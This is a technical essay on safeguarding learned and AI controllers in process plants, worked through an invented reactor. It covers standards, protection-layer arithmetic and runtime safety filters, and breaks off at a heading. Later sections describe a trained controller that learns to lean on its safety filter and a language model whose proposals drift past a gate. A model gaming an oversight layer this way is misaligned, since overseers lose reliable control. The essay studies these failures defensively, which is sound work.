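The controller at Yokkaichi began by advising operators and later moved the valves itself, within rule-based limits. Advice is only a safeguard if the operator has time to judge it. The reactor's controller produces a new cooling setting every ten seconds, and no operator could assess every one for a whole shift. An adviser would have to work on slower decisions, which gives up some of the benefit of fast control.

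### A chart from three nuclear regulators

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), Britain (ONR) and the United States (NRC), places uses of AI in four regions of a chart. One axis is how much a failure would matter for safety or security, and the other is how much the system does without people.

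| Region | Effect of a failure | Who acts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none | People, using the AI's output | Summarising production records |
| 2 | Little or none | The AI, with little or no supervision | Adjusting the heating in site offices |
| 3 | Possibly serious | People, with time to check the output | Helping to design or maintain a safety system |
| 4 | Possibly serious | The AI, before anyone could check | Optimising control or protection |

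In region 3 the main danger is an error that nobody notices, so the regulators want thorough verification of every output. In region 4 there is no time for thorough verification, so either the AI has to work properly or sturdier equipment has to handle its failures. The reactor's learned controller belongs in region 4.

In another of the regulators' examples, an AI analyses maintenance records for a nuclear plant's turbine and recommends dropping some of the work. With less maintenance, the turbine trips spuriously more often. Each trip can shut down the reactor, so the reactor's protection has to act more often. The AI never touches a safety system, so its owner might well have thought it harmless and placed it in region 1. Finding this kind of problem requires calculating the risk. The regulators don't offer the chart for that, though it helps to start a discussion.

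### Resting the safety claim on conventional equipment

For a system in region 4, engineers can try to show either that it works or that the plant can withstand its failures. In *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026), Bye, a researcher at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, makes the case for relying on the second approach. Bye starts with a learning agent that controlled the level of a tank in the chemical industry, a task that a conventional controller could not do, and asks what a nuclear plant would need before it could use such an agent.

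Bye proposes confining the agent to limited inputs and outputs so that engineers can test it for exactly its intended use. Nuclear risk analysts ask what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Bye argues that confinement and testing address the first two questions and that back-up safety systems address the third. The safety claim may then "rest upon the traditional systems, not the AI".

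Testing supports this argument less strongly than the back-up systems do. Flat, the invented controller that stops adding cooling above 360 K, passes every test drawn from familiar data, so testing could badly underestimate how often it will fail. A back-up trip at 370 K works the same way whatever made the tank hot.

Bye leaves open what criteria a system must meet to count as confined. The reactor's controller has a single output and no network connection to the trip, so it is tightly confined by most definitions. But it still affects the trip through the tank, because its cooling settings determine how often the liquid reaches 370 K.

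### The protection-layer sum

Process engineers use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to check whether a plant has enough protection. They estimate how often an accident would happen if no protection existed, then multiply that frequency by the probability that each layer fails on demand. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the formula for a single layer as the demand rate times the probability of failure on demand.

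Suppose the reactor's owner will accept one runaway per 100,000 years, counting only those that neither the trip nor the relief system stops. Under the conventional controller, the tank gets dangerously hot once in ten years, which is 0.1 demands a year. The trip and the relief system each fail on 1 demand in 100. The frequency of runaways is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year

or one per 100,000 years, so the reactor just meets its target. As in the second section, the hotter-running learned controller raises this to one demand a year:

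1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

That is one runaway per 10,000 years, ten times the acceptable rate. The trip and the relief system have not changed, and the learned controller is part of neither, so an assessor who inspected only the safety equipment would find no difference.

Engineers could make up the difference by improving the trip until it fails on only 1 demand in 1,000, which usually means extra sensors and valves and more frequent tests. Or they could reduce the controller's authority. The hand-written rule from the first section keeps the tank under 365 K whatever the controller does below 362.5 K, so it can serve as an override that takes over the cooling at that temperature. IEC 61511, the functional-safety standard for process plants, allows engineers to count a function of the ordinary control system as a protection layer. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, explains that they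 may credit it with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. If the override fails on 1 demand in 10, the sum becomes

1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year

and the reactor meets its target again. The owner gives up the extra output from running hotter, and the override has to be independent of the learned controller to earn the credit.

The first number in the sum is the least certain. Under IEC 61511, engineers may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, a limit set in what Kenexis calls probably the most argued-over sentence in the standard. The limit is about 0.09 failures a year, so the conventional controller's 0.1 is close to the lowest rate anyone may claim. If a learned controller cut demands to 0.02 a year, the plant would be safer, but the engineers could not use that figure unless they treated the controller as a safety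 system.

Engineers still need evidence to claim a figure of 0.1 for a learned controller, even though the limit allows it. According to CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system.

### When layers fail together

Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 is only correct if the trip and the relief system fail independently. Suppose one trip failure in ten has a cause that also disables the relief system. Both then fail together on slightly more than 1 demand in 1,000, instead of 1 in 10,000. Even at the conventional controller's rate of 0.1 demands a year, the reactor would run away about once in 9,000 years, eleven times as often as allowed. The corrosion inhibitor that plugged the Texas City tower was a shared cause of this kind.

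A single fault can also create the demand and disable the layer that should meet it, as with the stuck thermometer that the controller and the trip shared. If it sticks once in 100 years, and the trip's probability of failure in that event is 1, the sum is

0.01 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

This thermometer would cause ten times as many runaways as the owner accepts from all causes combined. A separate thermometer for the trip would cost little compared with those runaways.

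Giving the controller more authority can also weaken a layer. Suppose the developers let it choose the feed as well as the cooling, and it picks the richer feed, which heats the tank by up to 1.5 K per step. The tank could then go from 370 K to 380 K in 67 seconds instead of 100. A trip that needs 80 seconds to stop the reaction was fast enough before, but at full heating it would now always be too slow, even with all its parts working. Engineers therefore have to recheck the assumptions behind every layer whenever they let the controller adjust something new.

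Duplicating the controller doesn't add a layer of protection. A standby copy of Flat would have the same flaw as the original, and Kenexis warns that a control system's standby processor is not redundancy.

### When demands become frequent

The calculation assumes that demands are rare compared with tests of the trip. If technicians test the trip once a year, a hidden fault lasts six months on average before they find it. A trip that fails on 1 demand in 100 must be broken 1% of the time, so it develops a hidden fault about once in 50 years, or 0.02 times a year.

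Now suppose a learned controller makes 50 demands a year. The formula predicts 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 trip failures a year, which is impossible for a trip that breaks only 0.02 times a year. If the staff repair it the first time it fails to act, trip failures can't exceed 0.02 a year however many demands there are. Including the relief system, the upper limit is

0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 runaways per year

or one per 5,000 years. That is far fewer than the simple formula predicts, but still twenty times the target.

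For this reason the standards use a different measure when demands are frequent, the number of dangerous failures per hour. Both measures define the safety integrity levels (SIL), which set how reliable a safety function must be and how strictly engineers must develop it. Lundteigen gives the ranges:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand, for rare demands | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent demands |
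|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The changeover from low to high demand comes at one demand a year, exactly the rate the learned controller causes in the main example. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) counts that rate as low demand, while Lundteigen counts it as high. The simple formula still works at that rate, though it overstates the frequency of runaways by about a third.

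The upper limit on trip failures also lets designers meet the target without knowing anything about the controller. If the trip failed dangerously only once in 1,000 years, the plant would have at most 0.001 × 0.01 runaways a year, or one per 100,000 years, even if the controller made a demand every day. Such a trip would have about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, near the strict end of SIL 2, which is difficult but achievable. This is the strongest form of Bye's argument, since the safety claim then rests on conventional equipment alone. It still requires independent layers and a trip fast enough for anything the controller can cause. The plant would also have to tolerate the shutdowns, and every shutdown and restart wears equipment and brings its own hazards.

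### What the standards allow

IEC 61508 is mainly for manufacturers of safety equipment, while plant owners and engineering companies use IEC 61511 when they assemble that equipment into a plant. Lundteigen writes that the current (2010) edition of IEC 61508 does not permit AI. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* gives a more exact reading, in which the standard does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and takes no position at SIL 1. A developer who uses a technique the standard does not recommend has to justify it to the assessor, which would be very hard for a neural network.

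The first reason Lundteigen gives is the missing specification. It is also hard to review a trained network for design faults, simplify it enough to verify fully, or be sure that it will behave predictably whenever the plant needs it.

These objections concern safety functions. A learned controller in the ordinary control system is outside them, but it can still change how much work the safety functions have to do. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from the international standards bodies, covers that case. India adopted its text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It sorts uses of AI into four main levels:

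- **A:** the AI is part of a safety system while the plant runs.
- **B:** engineers use the AI only to develop a safety system.
- **C:** the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- **D:** the AI has no effect on the safety function, because of sufficient segregation and control of its behaviour.

The example for level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, so the reactor's controller belongs at that level. A firewall between the controller and the trip would not move the controller to level D, because it could still cause demands on the trip by changing conditions in the tank.

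TR 5469 also divides the technology into three classes. Existing standards are enough for class I, and class II needs additional methods. For class III, no known methods reduce the risk sufficiently at levels A to C. Deep-learning models are likely to be in class II or III. The reactor's developers would therefore have to find enough extra verification to justify class II, or the engineers would have to make the protection so reliable that the demand rate no longer matters. An assessor might accept the second option as level D, though the wording is open to interpretation.

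TR 5469 contains information but no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, will set requirements but is unfinished. DIN, the German standards body, lists Part 1, which contains the requirements, as a project in its website entry *Artificial intelligence*. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

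*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partners in the United States and six other countries. Operational technology means the computers and devices that run physical equipment. The agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. They also want owners to update their safety procedures to cover the new ways the AI can fail and how to bypass it. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

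For the reactor, the advice about thresholds is more useful than the advice about people. A person can't approve a setting every ten seconds, and CISA acknowledges that problems can escalate before operators notice them. A threshold works at any speed, provided it switches to the conventional controller early enough. Switching at 362.5 K kept the tank within its limit, but switching at 364.5 K was too late.

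### When to refuse a learned component

The case for refusal is strongest for the trip itself, because it has a complete specification that a simple circuit can carry out. A neural network would add ways to fail without doing the job any better. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out that engineering standards call for the simplest suitable technology, so that engineers can analyse how it fails. They add that AI would be very hard to justify where a failure would be disastrous and no conventional system could prevent the consequences.

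The protection-layer calculation gives another reason. If nobody can estimate how often a learned trip fails, a cautious engineer has to set its probability of failure to 1, giving it no credit. Even with the conventional controller's demand rate, the reactor would then run away once in 1,000 years, a hundred times too often.

*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) presents several learned trips with a vote between them as the option for cases where engineers have neither a conventional back-up nor known safe limits. It recommends diversity among the networks, including different teams, training data and sensors. The other kinds of diversity may achieve little without different training data. Three teams working from records in which the heating never exceeded 0.5 K per step could all produce something like Flat, and all three trips would then vote for the same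 wrong answer.

In *AI and Functional safety*, Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) expected AI to be used inside a safety function only "in rare cases". They said such uses would need extra steps that existing functional-safety standards do not cover, such as monitoring for drift and deciding when to retrain. In *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues (2023) found that uses of AI at nuclear plants were mostly outside safety-related functions.

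But refusing a learned system can leave people in danger. The three regulators give the example of a glove box, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. A machine doing this work might occasionally damage the cabinet, but the regulators suggest that this risk could be negligible compared with the radiation dose the workers would avoid. An assessor who counted only the machine's failures would keep workers at the glove box without considering the radiation they receive there.

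The history of safety equipment also counts against permanent refusal. Until the 1980s, engineers built trips from electromechanical relays. As Lundteigen recounts, many of them opposed programmable controllers because software was harder to understand and verify, could hide faults for years and was too easy to change. They now rely on programmable safety systems, which report their own faults and can handle far larger plants. The parallel is imperfect because engineers made software acceptable partly by restricting programming languages and certifying the tools. Both measures depend on a program that people can read, and nobody has an equivalent for a large neural network yet.

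A learned component can also add protection without replacing any. For example, a network trained to recognise unreacted feed might have warned of the batch explosion in the first section, which a high-temperature trip could not do. If the network can request a shutdown but never block one, the worst it can do is stop the plant needlessly. TR 5469 assigns level C to AI that clearly provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical.

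One false alarm per 1,000 hours would shut the reactor down about nine times a year, and operators might soon switch the detector off. Engineers could instead let the detector stop only the feed, which costs less than a shutdown and would have kept unreacted material from building up in that batch.

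## Checking each action before it reaches the plant

Engineers can also leave the learned controller in charge at every temperature and add a safety filter, which tests each proposed action against a plant model and replaces it if it is unsafe. A filter keeps more of the benefit of training than the override at 362.5 K, because the override takes the cooling away from the controller completely, while the filter changes only unsafe actions. But safety then depends on the model, a set of measurements and a calculation that has to finish on time.

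### Looking one step ahead

The simplest filter predicts the next temperature and rejects any setting that could take it past the limit set by the written rules. Suppose the reactor is at 364 K with the cooling off and the reaction at full heat, and the learned controller proposes to leave the cooling off. The next reading will be 365 K, which is at the limit, so the filter permits it. Ten seconds later, no available setting can keep the tank within the limit. Holding it at 365 K takes 1 K of cooling per step, and the valve can add only 0.25 K. Even if the cooling increases as fast as it can, the temperature rises to 365.75 K, 366.25 K and then 366.5 K before it levels off.

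Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a filter of this kind on a simulated grid. The filter simulated each proposed switching action one step ahead and rejected any that would overload a line. Over 30 episodes of at most 200 steps, the learned controller kept the grid running for an average of 164.3 steps without the filter and 187.6 with it. The heaviest line loading fell from 92% to 89% of capacity. An average below 200 means that some episodes still ended early, even though the filter had checked every action.

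### The states the plant can stay in

The one-step filter fails because it checks only whether the next state is within the limit, not whether the plant can stay within the limit from there. An invariant set is a set of states from which the plant can be kept within its limits for ever. From each state in the set, some available action leads to another state in the set, whatever the disturbance.

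For the reactor, a state consists of the temperature and the current cooling setting, because the setting determines how quickly the cooling can catch up. As in the proof of the hand-written rule, a tank at full heat gains 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.5 K while the cooling rises from zero, so the highest safe temperature with the cooling off is 363.5 K. The same sum gives the rest of the set:

| Current cooling (K per step) | Further rise at full heating | Highest temperature in the set |
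|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 K | 363.5 K |
| 0.25 | 0.75 K | 364.25 K |
| 0.5 | 0.25 K | 364.75 K |
| 0.75 or more | None | 365 K |

If r(c) stands for the further rise when the cooling is at c, the correct filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

minimise |c − c_proposed|

subject to 0 ≤ c ≤ 2, |c − c_last| ≤ 0.25 and T + 1 − c + r(c) ≤ 365

The check considers only settings that the valve can reach and that would leave the tank in the invariant set after a step of full heating, and picks the one closest to the controller's proposal.

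Suppose the controller always proposes zero cooling while the reaction runs at full heat. The filter accepts zero cooling at 362.5 K. At 363.5 K it must begin raising the cooling, to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and then 1 K per step, and the tank settles at exactly 365 K. Waiting until 364 K would be too late, because the tank would peak at 365.5 K even if the cooling began to rise immediately. The filter sometimes has to act a little earlier because readings come only every ten seconds. At 363 K, for example, another step without cooling could bring the tank to 364 K, so the filter sets the cooling to 0.125 K per step.

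This set took a few lines of arithmetic to compute because the reactor has only two state variables. The tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers can compute the largest such set for other plants by working backwards from the forbidden states on a grid. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 values per variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points and six need a trillion. Practical designs avoid this calculation in different ways.

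### Switching to a fallback controller

In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, a simpler, verified fallback controller stands by while a more capable but unverified one runs the plant. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a decision module that hands control to the fallback whenever the system approaches the edge of its safe envelope, and notes that the pattern has since spread to flight control and spacecraft. Zheng and colleagues put the same arrangement at the bottom of their proposed design for systems that include language models. *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization* (Heydari Shahna, 2025) describes a control system for heavy mobile machinery that combines a neural network with a robust conventional controller and places two safety layers above them.

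For the reactor, the fallback would be the hand-written rule from the first section. The decision module has to switch to that rule while it can still succeed. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines a backup's recoverable set as the states from which the backup can bring the plant to safety within a given time without breaking a limit. One common test simulates the learned controller's next action followed by the backup. If the whole trajectory stays within the limits and ends in a state known to be safe, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

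A weak fallback reduces the usable operating range. If the reactor's fallback could raise the cooling by only 0.125 K per step, the tank would warm by 3.5 K before the cooling caught up, and the fallback would have to start at 361.5 K instead of 363.5 K. If each kelvin adds 1% to output, as in the second section, losing those 2 K would lower output by about 2%.

The test can also be too cautious, because it measures what the fallback could do, and the learned controller may have been about to raise the cooling itself. Kim and colleagues compare the one-step test with a method called gatekeeper, which looks for the latest moment when switching would still be safe. They prove that gatekeeper lets the learned controller keep running in every state where the one-step test does, and sometimes in additional states.

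### Shields built from temporal-logic rules

The filter above does not enforce the reactor's timed rule, which gives the tank 100 seconds to return to 362.5 K. It would let the tank stay at 365 K all day with the cooling at 1 K per step. A shield can enforce both the timed rule and the limit. In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields built from temporal logic rules to reinforcement learning.

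Engineers build a shield by dividing the plant's states into a finite number of cells and adding a counter for each timed rule. They cross out every cell that breaks a rule. Then they cross out any cell where every cooling setting leaves some possible heating that leads to a crossed-out cell, and repeat this step until nothing changes. The shield stores the safe cooling settings for each remaining cell, so it only has to look them up during operation.

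The reactor needs at most 61 × 9 × 11 = 6,039 cells, covering temperatures from 350 to 365 K in steps of 0.25 K, nine cooling settings and eleven counter values. A computer can process those almost instantly. In the example above, where the first reading above 362.5 K is 363.5 K, the shield could let the tank stay at 365 K for two extra steps. After that, the cooling would have to rise further to meet the deadline.

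Temperatures must be rounded up, or the shield may treat a dangerous state as safe. Size is a bigger obstacle, because a shield covering two such reactors together would need about 36 million cells, and one covering a whole refinery would be infeasible. Shields suit small systems that have a few discrete choices, such as which pumps to run, and rules about timing or order.

### Control barrier functions

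A control barrier function replaces the table of safe states with a formula. The formula, b, is zero or positive inside a safe set and negative outside it. In the version with a single constant γ between 0 and 1, the filter permits an action only if

b(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · b(current state)

so the plant may use up at most a fraction γ of its remaining margin in one step.

The formula for the reactor has to account for the slow valve, so b = 365 − T − r(c). With γ = 1 this gives the correct filter. With γ = 0.5 the filter starts to intervene above 361.5 K instead of 362.5 K, which makes its corrections gentler but restricts operation in some of the hotter range. The more obvious formula, b = 365 − T, ignores the valve's delay. With γ = 1 it reproduces the one-step filter, under which the tank reached 366.5 K.

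That constant needs as much scrutiny as the limit. *FAITH* (2026) compared settings for a barrier-type filter on a simple simulated task of moving an object. One setting scored 99.95% on safety and a looser one scored 0%. The looser setting earned a higher reward (−187 versus −241), so a developer tuning for performance would have chosen it.

Barrier filters run quickly once someone has found a valid formula. Schoellig and colleagues write that finding one is generally difficult for nonlinear plants, and that the result usually covers only part of the true safe set. Barrier filters suit fast loops with well-understood equations, such as those in power electronics.

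### Keeping a safe plan in reserve

*Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) explains how a predictive safety filter checks actions without computing the whole invariant set. Before an action goes ahead, the filter looks for a plan that begins with it, respects every limit and ends in a small set of states already known to be safe.

For the reactor, that small set could be any temperature up to 365 K with the cooling at 1 K per step or more, since the temperature can't rise from there. A plan that starts with zero cooling needs five steps to reach the set, with settings of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Starting from 362.5 K, the plan works and the temperature peaks at 365 K. Starting from 362.6 K, the same plan would exceed 365 K, so the filter searches for the smallest first setting that has a safe plan.

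The filter applies the first setting, stores the rest of the plan and searches again ten seconds later. If the new search fails, the plant follows the stored plan, as *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) prescribes. A planning horizon that is too short makes the filter too cautious, but not unsafe. With only three steps, for example, the filter would find no plan with the cooling off even at 350 K, because the valve could not reach the small set in time.

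This check requires solving an optimisation problem at every step. Computers do this quickly and reliably when the plant equations and limits are linear, but less so when they are not. But the check lets engineers change a limit while the plant runs, for example when a different feed needs a lower temperature, without building a new table or formula.

| Design | What engineers need | Where it fits best |
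|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A verified conventional controller | Plants that already run on one |
| Shield | A small finite model | Few discrete choices, rules about timing |
| Control barrier function | A valid formula for the margin | Fast loops with known equations |
| Predictive safety filter | A model quick enough to plan with | Slower processes, limits that change |

All four would work on the invented reactor, but Simplex is the sensible choice because its hand-written rule already has a proof and also satisfies the timed rule if it takes over at 362.5 K. A predictive filter would be worth the extra work if operating in those last few kelvin earned enough money.

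### What recent experiments found

Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, added a barrier filter to the conventional controls of two simulated power grids. On the smaller grid, a rise in load pushed voltage past its limit without the filter, but every monitored voltage and frequency stayed within limits with it. The equipment on the larger grid, a standard model of the New England grid, was not strong enough to keep them all within limits. Their figures imply that, during a moderate rise in load, the worst voltage went past its limit by about 11% of the nominal value without the filter and 3% with it. In a more severe test, the grid collapsed after 2.6 seconds without the filter. With the filter it did not collapse, but its voltage was outside the limit.

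The calculation had to finish within 20 milliseconds. In the severe test it took 15.4 milliseconds on average but 86.9 at worst. Most of that time went into computing the barrier conditions from the grid equations rather than choosing the action. Preparing those equations for a 140-bus network did not finish in practical time. The filter therefore looks useful as an extra layer of control, but not yet fast enough to rely on at every step.

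A language model can also propose actions to a filter. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash set purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes, while conventional controllers handled the rest of the control. Before each target took effect, a gate ran a copy of the simulation 30 minutes ahead and checked it against nine limits. If the copy broke any of them, the column kept the last target the gate had accepted.

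The gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, 534 of them because the normal purity target sat exactly on a safety limit, so the slightest overshoot counted as a violation. Of the 590 blocks, 221 replaced the normal target with the same target, and 318 usefully corrected a proposal that had strayed from it. The other 51 ended the run because no target had been accepted yet. At one operating point this happened in all 50 runs, although the column behaved well there. Rosenthal suggests moving the target slightly inside the limit but did not test the change.

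The gate also let slow drift through at first. In some runs the language model responded to a drop in purity by lowering its target to match, again and again. The gate passed each early proposal because the next 30 minutes looked fine. It stopped the drift later and kept the damage small. At the worst operating point, the 95th-percentile accumulated error fell from 11.46 to 0.77 (mole fraction times minutes). But the last accepted target had already drifted by then, and none of the runs that Rosenthal checked returned to normal purity within the hour. In a test where 6 of 10 runs had drifted, adding one sentence to the model's instructions prevented the drift altogether.

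The gate ran on a copy of the same simulation that stood in for the plant, so Rosenthal's experiment barely tests how the gate performs when its plant model is wrong. It is also unclear whether this plant needed the language model. Without the gate, the language model's error when feed conditions changed was about ten times that of a conventional optimiser, though it was nearly three times better at bringing the column to its target from an unfamiliar starting point.

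In *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader*, Roullier, Chevet and colleagues (2026) fitted a predictive filter to a 23.2-ton loader that cannot measure its own gear or hydraulic pressures. A learned controller follows speed commands, updating 100 times a second, and the filter corrects those commands four times a second. Because a learned model of the loader was too slow for planning, the filter uses simple equations that describe the loader and its learned controller together, plus a margin for the equations' error. They report that the filter avoided every obstacle in simulation, and that it ran in real time and kept the real loader safe under production conditions. Anyone who retrains the controller has to check the margin again, because the equations describe the controller's behaviour as well as the loader's.

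A filter can also have drawbacks other than reduced output. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (2026), a filtered heating controller met every request to adjust a simulated building's demand to support the grid, but doing so in extreme weather could leave the occupants less comfortable.

Some researchers train the filter too. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried this on several simulated systems, including a process with four connected tanks. But a learned filter must itself be assured. In the robot simulations of *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a neural filter made violations during training much rarer but came with no guarantee. For a simulated car, a filter that checked whether the car could still brake to a stop was provably valid.

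### How filters fail

**The plant model is wrong.** Suppose the true heating reaches 1.2 K per step, while the reactor's filter assumes at most 1 K. At 363.5 K with the cooling off, the filter starts raising the cooling at full speed, as it should. The tank still warms by 0.95, 0.7, 0.45 and 0.2 K over the next four steps and peaks at 365.8 K, above the limit but well below the trip at 370 K. To stay within the limit, the filter would have had to start at 362.7 K. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. This error could show up in the filter's log after a single step. Adding the cooling back to the change in temperature gives the heating, and 1.2 K is more than the model's maximum.

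**The sensor data are bad.** If the thermometer reads 0.5 K low, the filter begins raising the cooling when the true temperature is 364 K, and the tank peaks at 365.5 K. Engineers can allow for a known error by lowering the filter's limit, but that doesn't work for a thermometer stuck at 355 K, because the filter would approve zero cooling until the trip activated. Many plants also have quantities that must be estimated because they can't be measured. *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems* (2022) extends predictive filters to that case. The log should contain the raw readings of at least two thermometers, since the filter's own estimate would look normal even when a thermometer is faulty.

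A disturbance, a sticking valve or a late handover can put the plant outside the invariant set, where the optimisation has no solution and the check can find no safe action. How the software responds is a design decision that is easy to forget. If the tank is at 364 K with the cooling off and the heating at full, and the software holds the last setting, the tank reaches its trip point in one minute. If the software instead raises the cooling as fast as possible, the temperature peaks at 365.5 K.

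When no action satisfies every limit, the usual remedy is slack, which lets the filter exceed a limit at a large penalty so that it can still find the least bad action. Albustami and colleagues used slack when their grid ran out of control power. Wabersich and Zeilinger designed a recovery problem that always has a solution and steers the plant back to where the ordinary filter works. A filter can also fail by computing its action too late. In *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (2026), slow filters and inverters at their power limit both led to frequency violations on a simulated grid. The log should therefore record the amount of slack, the number of failed searches and the computing time of every step.

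**The controls switch constantly.** Suppose the reactor's fallback takes over at 362.5 K and hands back control once the temperature drops below that. The learned controller lowers the cooling whenever it can, and heating is steady at 0.5 K per step. The cooling then climbs from zero to 1 K per step and falls back to zero every 80 seconds, or 1,080 times a day. This wears out the valve, but a temperature chart would show nothing wrong because the temperature never moves by more than 1 K.

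Engineers can prevent this by returning control only at a lower temperature, say after a minute below 361 K. Filters that correct one step at a time can cause similar oscillations. Roullier and colleagues note that correcting the whole plan reduces them. Engineers can watch for oscillations in the entries for handovers per hour and total valve travel.

**The controller can come to depend on the filter.** A controller that is trained with a filter in place and rewarded only for output has no incentive to propose safe actions. It may learn to propose zero cooling at all times, because the filter will always add what the tank needs. The plant then runs at its limit whenever the reaction is at full heat, and the filter determines all the cooling.

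This undermines the protection-layer calculation. The plant would rely on the filter constantly instead of once a year, so every dangerous failure would send the tank towards the trip. If the filter failed that way once a year, even with a perfect record until then, the reactor would run away ten times as often as its owner accepts.

Training under a filter still has advantages. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a filtered controller for a simulated drone broke limits 5.7 times per 1,000 training steps, compared with 13.8 and 24.5 for two penalty-based methods. But on limits not included in the filter, the filtered controllers did worse than controllers trained with a penalty for breaking each limit.

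Developers can discourage a controller from relying on the filter by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the filter changes an action. They can also switch the filter off in simulation and measure how long the controller stays within the limits. In operation, the best sign of reliance is the share of proposed actions that the filter changes. Malik likewise treats frequent rejections as evidence that a controller has not learned the constraints.

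| Failure | Log entries that reveal it |
|---|---|
| Wrong plant model | Predicted and measured temperature for each step, heating above the assumed maximum |
| Bad sensor data | Raw readings that disagree, or that stop fluctuating |
| No safe action left | Failed searches, slack, computing time |
| Constant switching | Handovers per hour, valve travel |
| Leaning on the filter | Proposed and applied settings side by side, share of proposals changed |

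When Rosenthal's gate blocks a proposal, it already records much of this, including the limit that triggered the block, the margin for all nine limits, the rejected target and its replacement. A plant should also record accepted proposals, because the slow drift in that experiment consisted entirely of accepted proposals until the gate stopped it. A separate computer should log the settings that reach the valve, because a filter that crashes also stops writing its own log.

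## Proving properties of the controller in a plant model

A safety filter checks each action while the plant runs, but engineers can also try to prove before start-up that a particular controller will keep the plant within its limits. Such a proof adds no calculation between valve movements. It could also have distinguished Flat from Rising, the two invented controllers that no test drawn from the data could tell apart.

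### How a verifier bounds a network

A neural network is a long formula, and its developers know every number in it. Many of the networks that current tools can verify consist mainly of ReLU units, where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and zero otherwise. Flat is a network with two such units:

c = 0.1·ReLU(T − 355) − 0.1·ReLU(T − 360)

Above 360 K the second unit cancels any further increase from the first. Rising has only the first unit.

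A person can read a formula that short without a tool. A network with thousands of units is much harder to analyse, because each unit can be on or off and the number of combinations doubles with every unit. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that verifying a neural network is NP-complete, which means roughly that no known method is fast in every case.

Verifiers avoid trying every combination by computing bounds. Take a network with an input x between 0 and 1 and the output

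y = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x)

and suppose that y must never exceed 0.6. The simplest method, interval bounds, carries a range through the network. Since x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the first unit gives something between 0 and 0.5. So does the second, and the sum is therefore at most 1. That doesn't prove the limit, although the limit holds, because y is just the distance between x and 0.5 and can't be more than 0.5. The interval method added two maxima that never occur at the same x.

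Splitting the input range at 0.5 solves the problem. For x from 0 to 0.5, the first unit is always zero and the second is at most 0.5. For x from 0.5 to 1, the first is at most 0.5 and the second is always zero. The output is therefore at most 0.5 in both halves, which proves that it stays within the limit of 0.6. If the bound for one half had still exceeded 0.6, the verifier would have split that half again, while also searching for an input that breaks the limit. Researchers call this procedure branch and bound.

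Tighter bounds reduce the need for splitting. A verifier can replace each unit with a straight line that never lies below it. Here the line for the first unit is 0.5x and the line for the second is 0.5 − 0.5x. The x terms cancel, so the sum is 0.5 and the proof needs no split. Lines give tighter bounds than ranges because they preserve the two units' dependence on the same x. In a deep network, the gaps between lines and units add up from layer to layer, so tools still have to split. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools combine line bounds with splitting and run on graphics processors.

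### What the tools can handle

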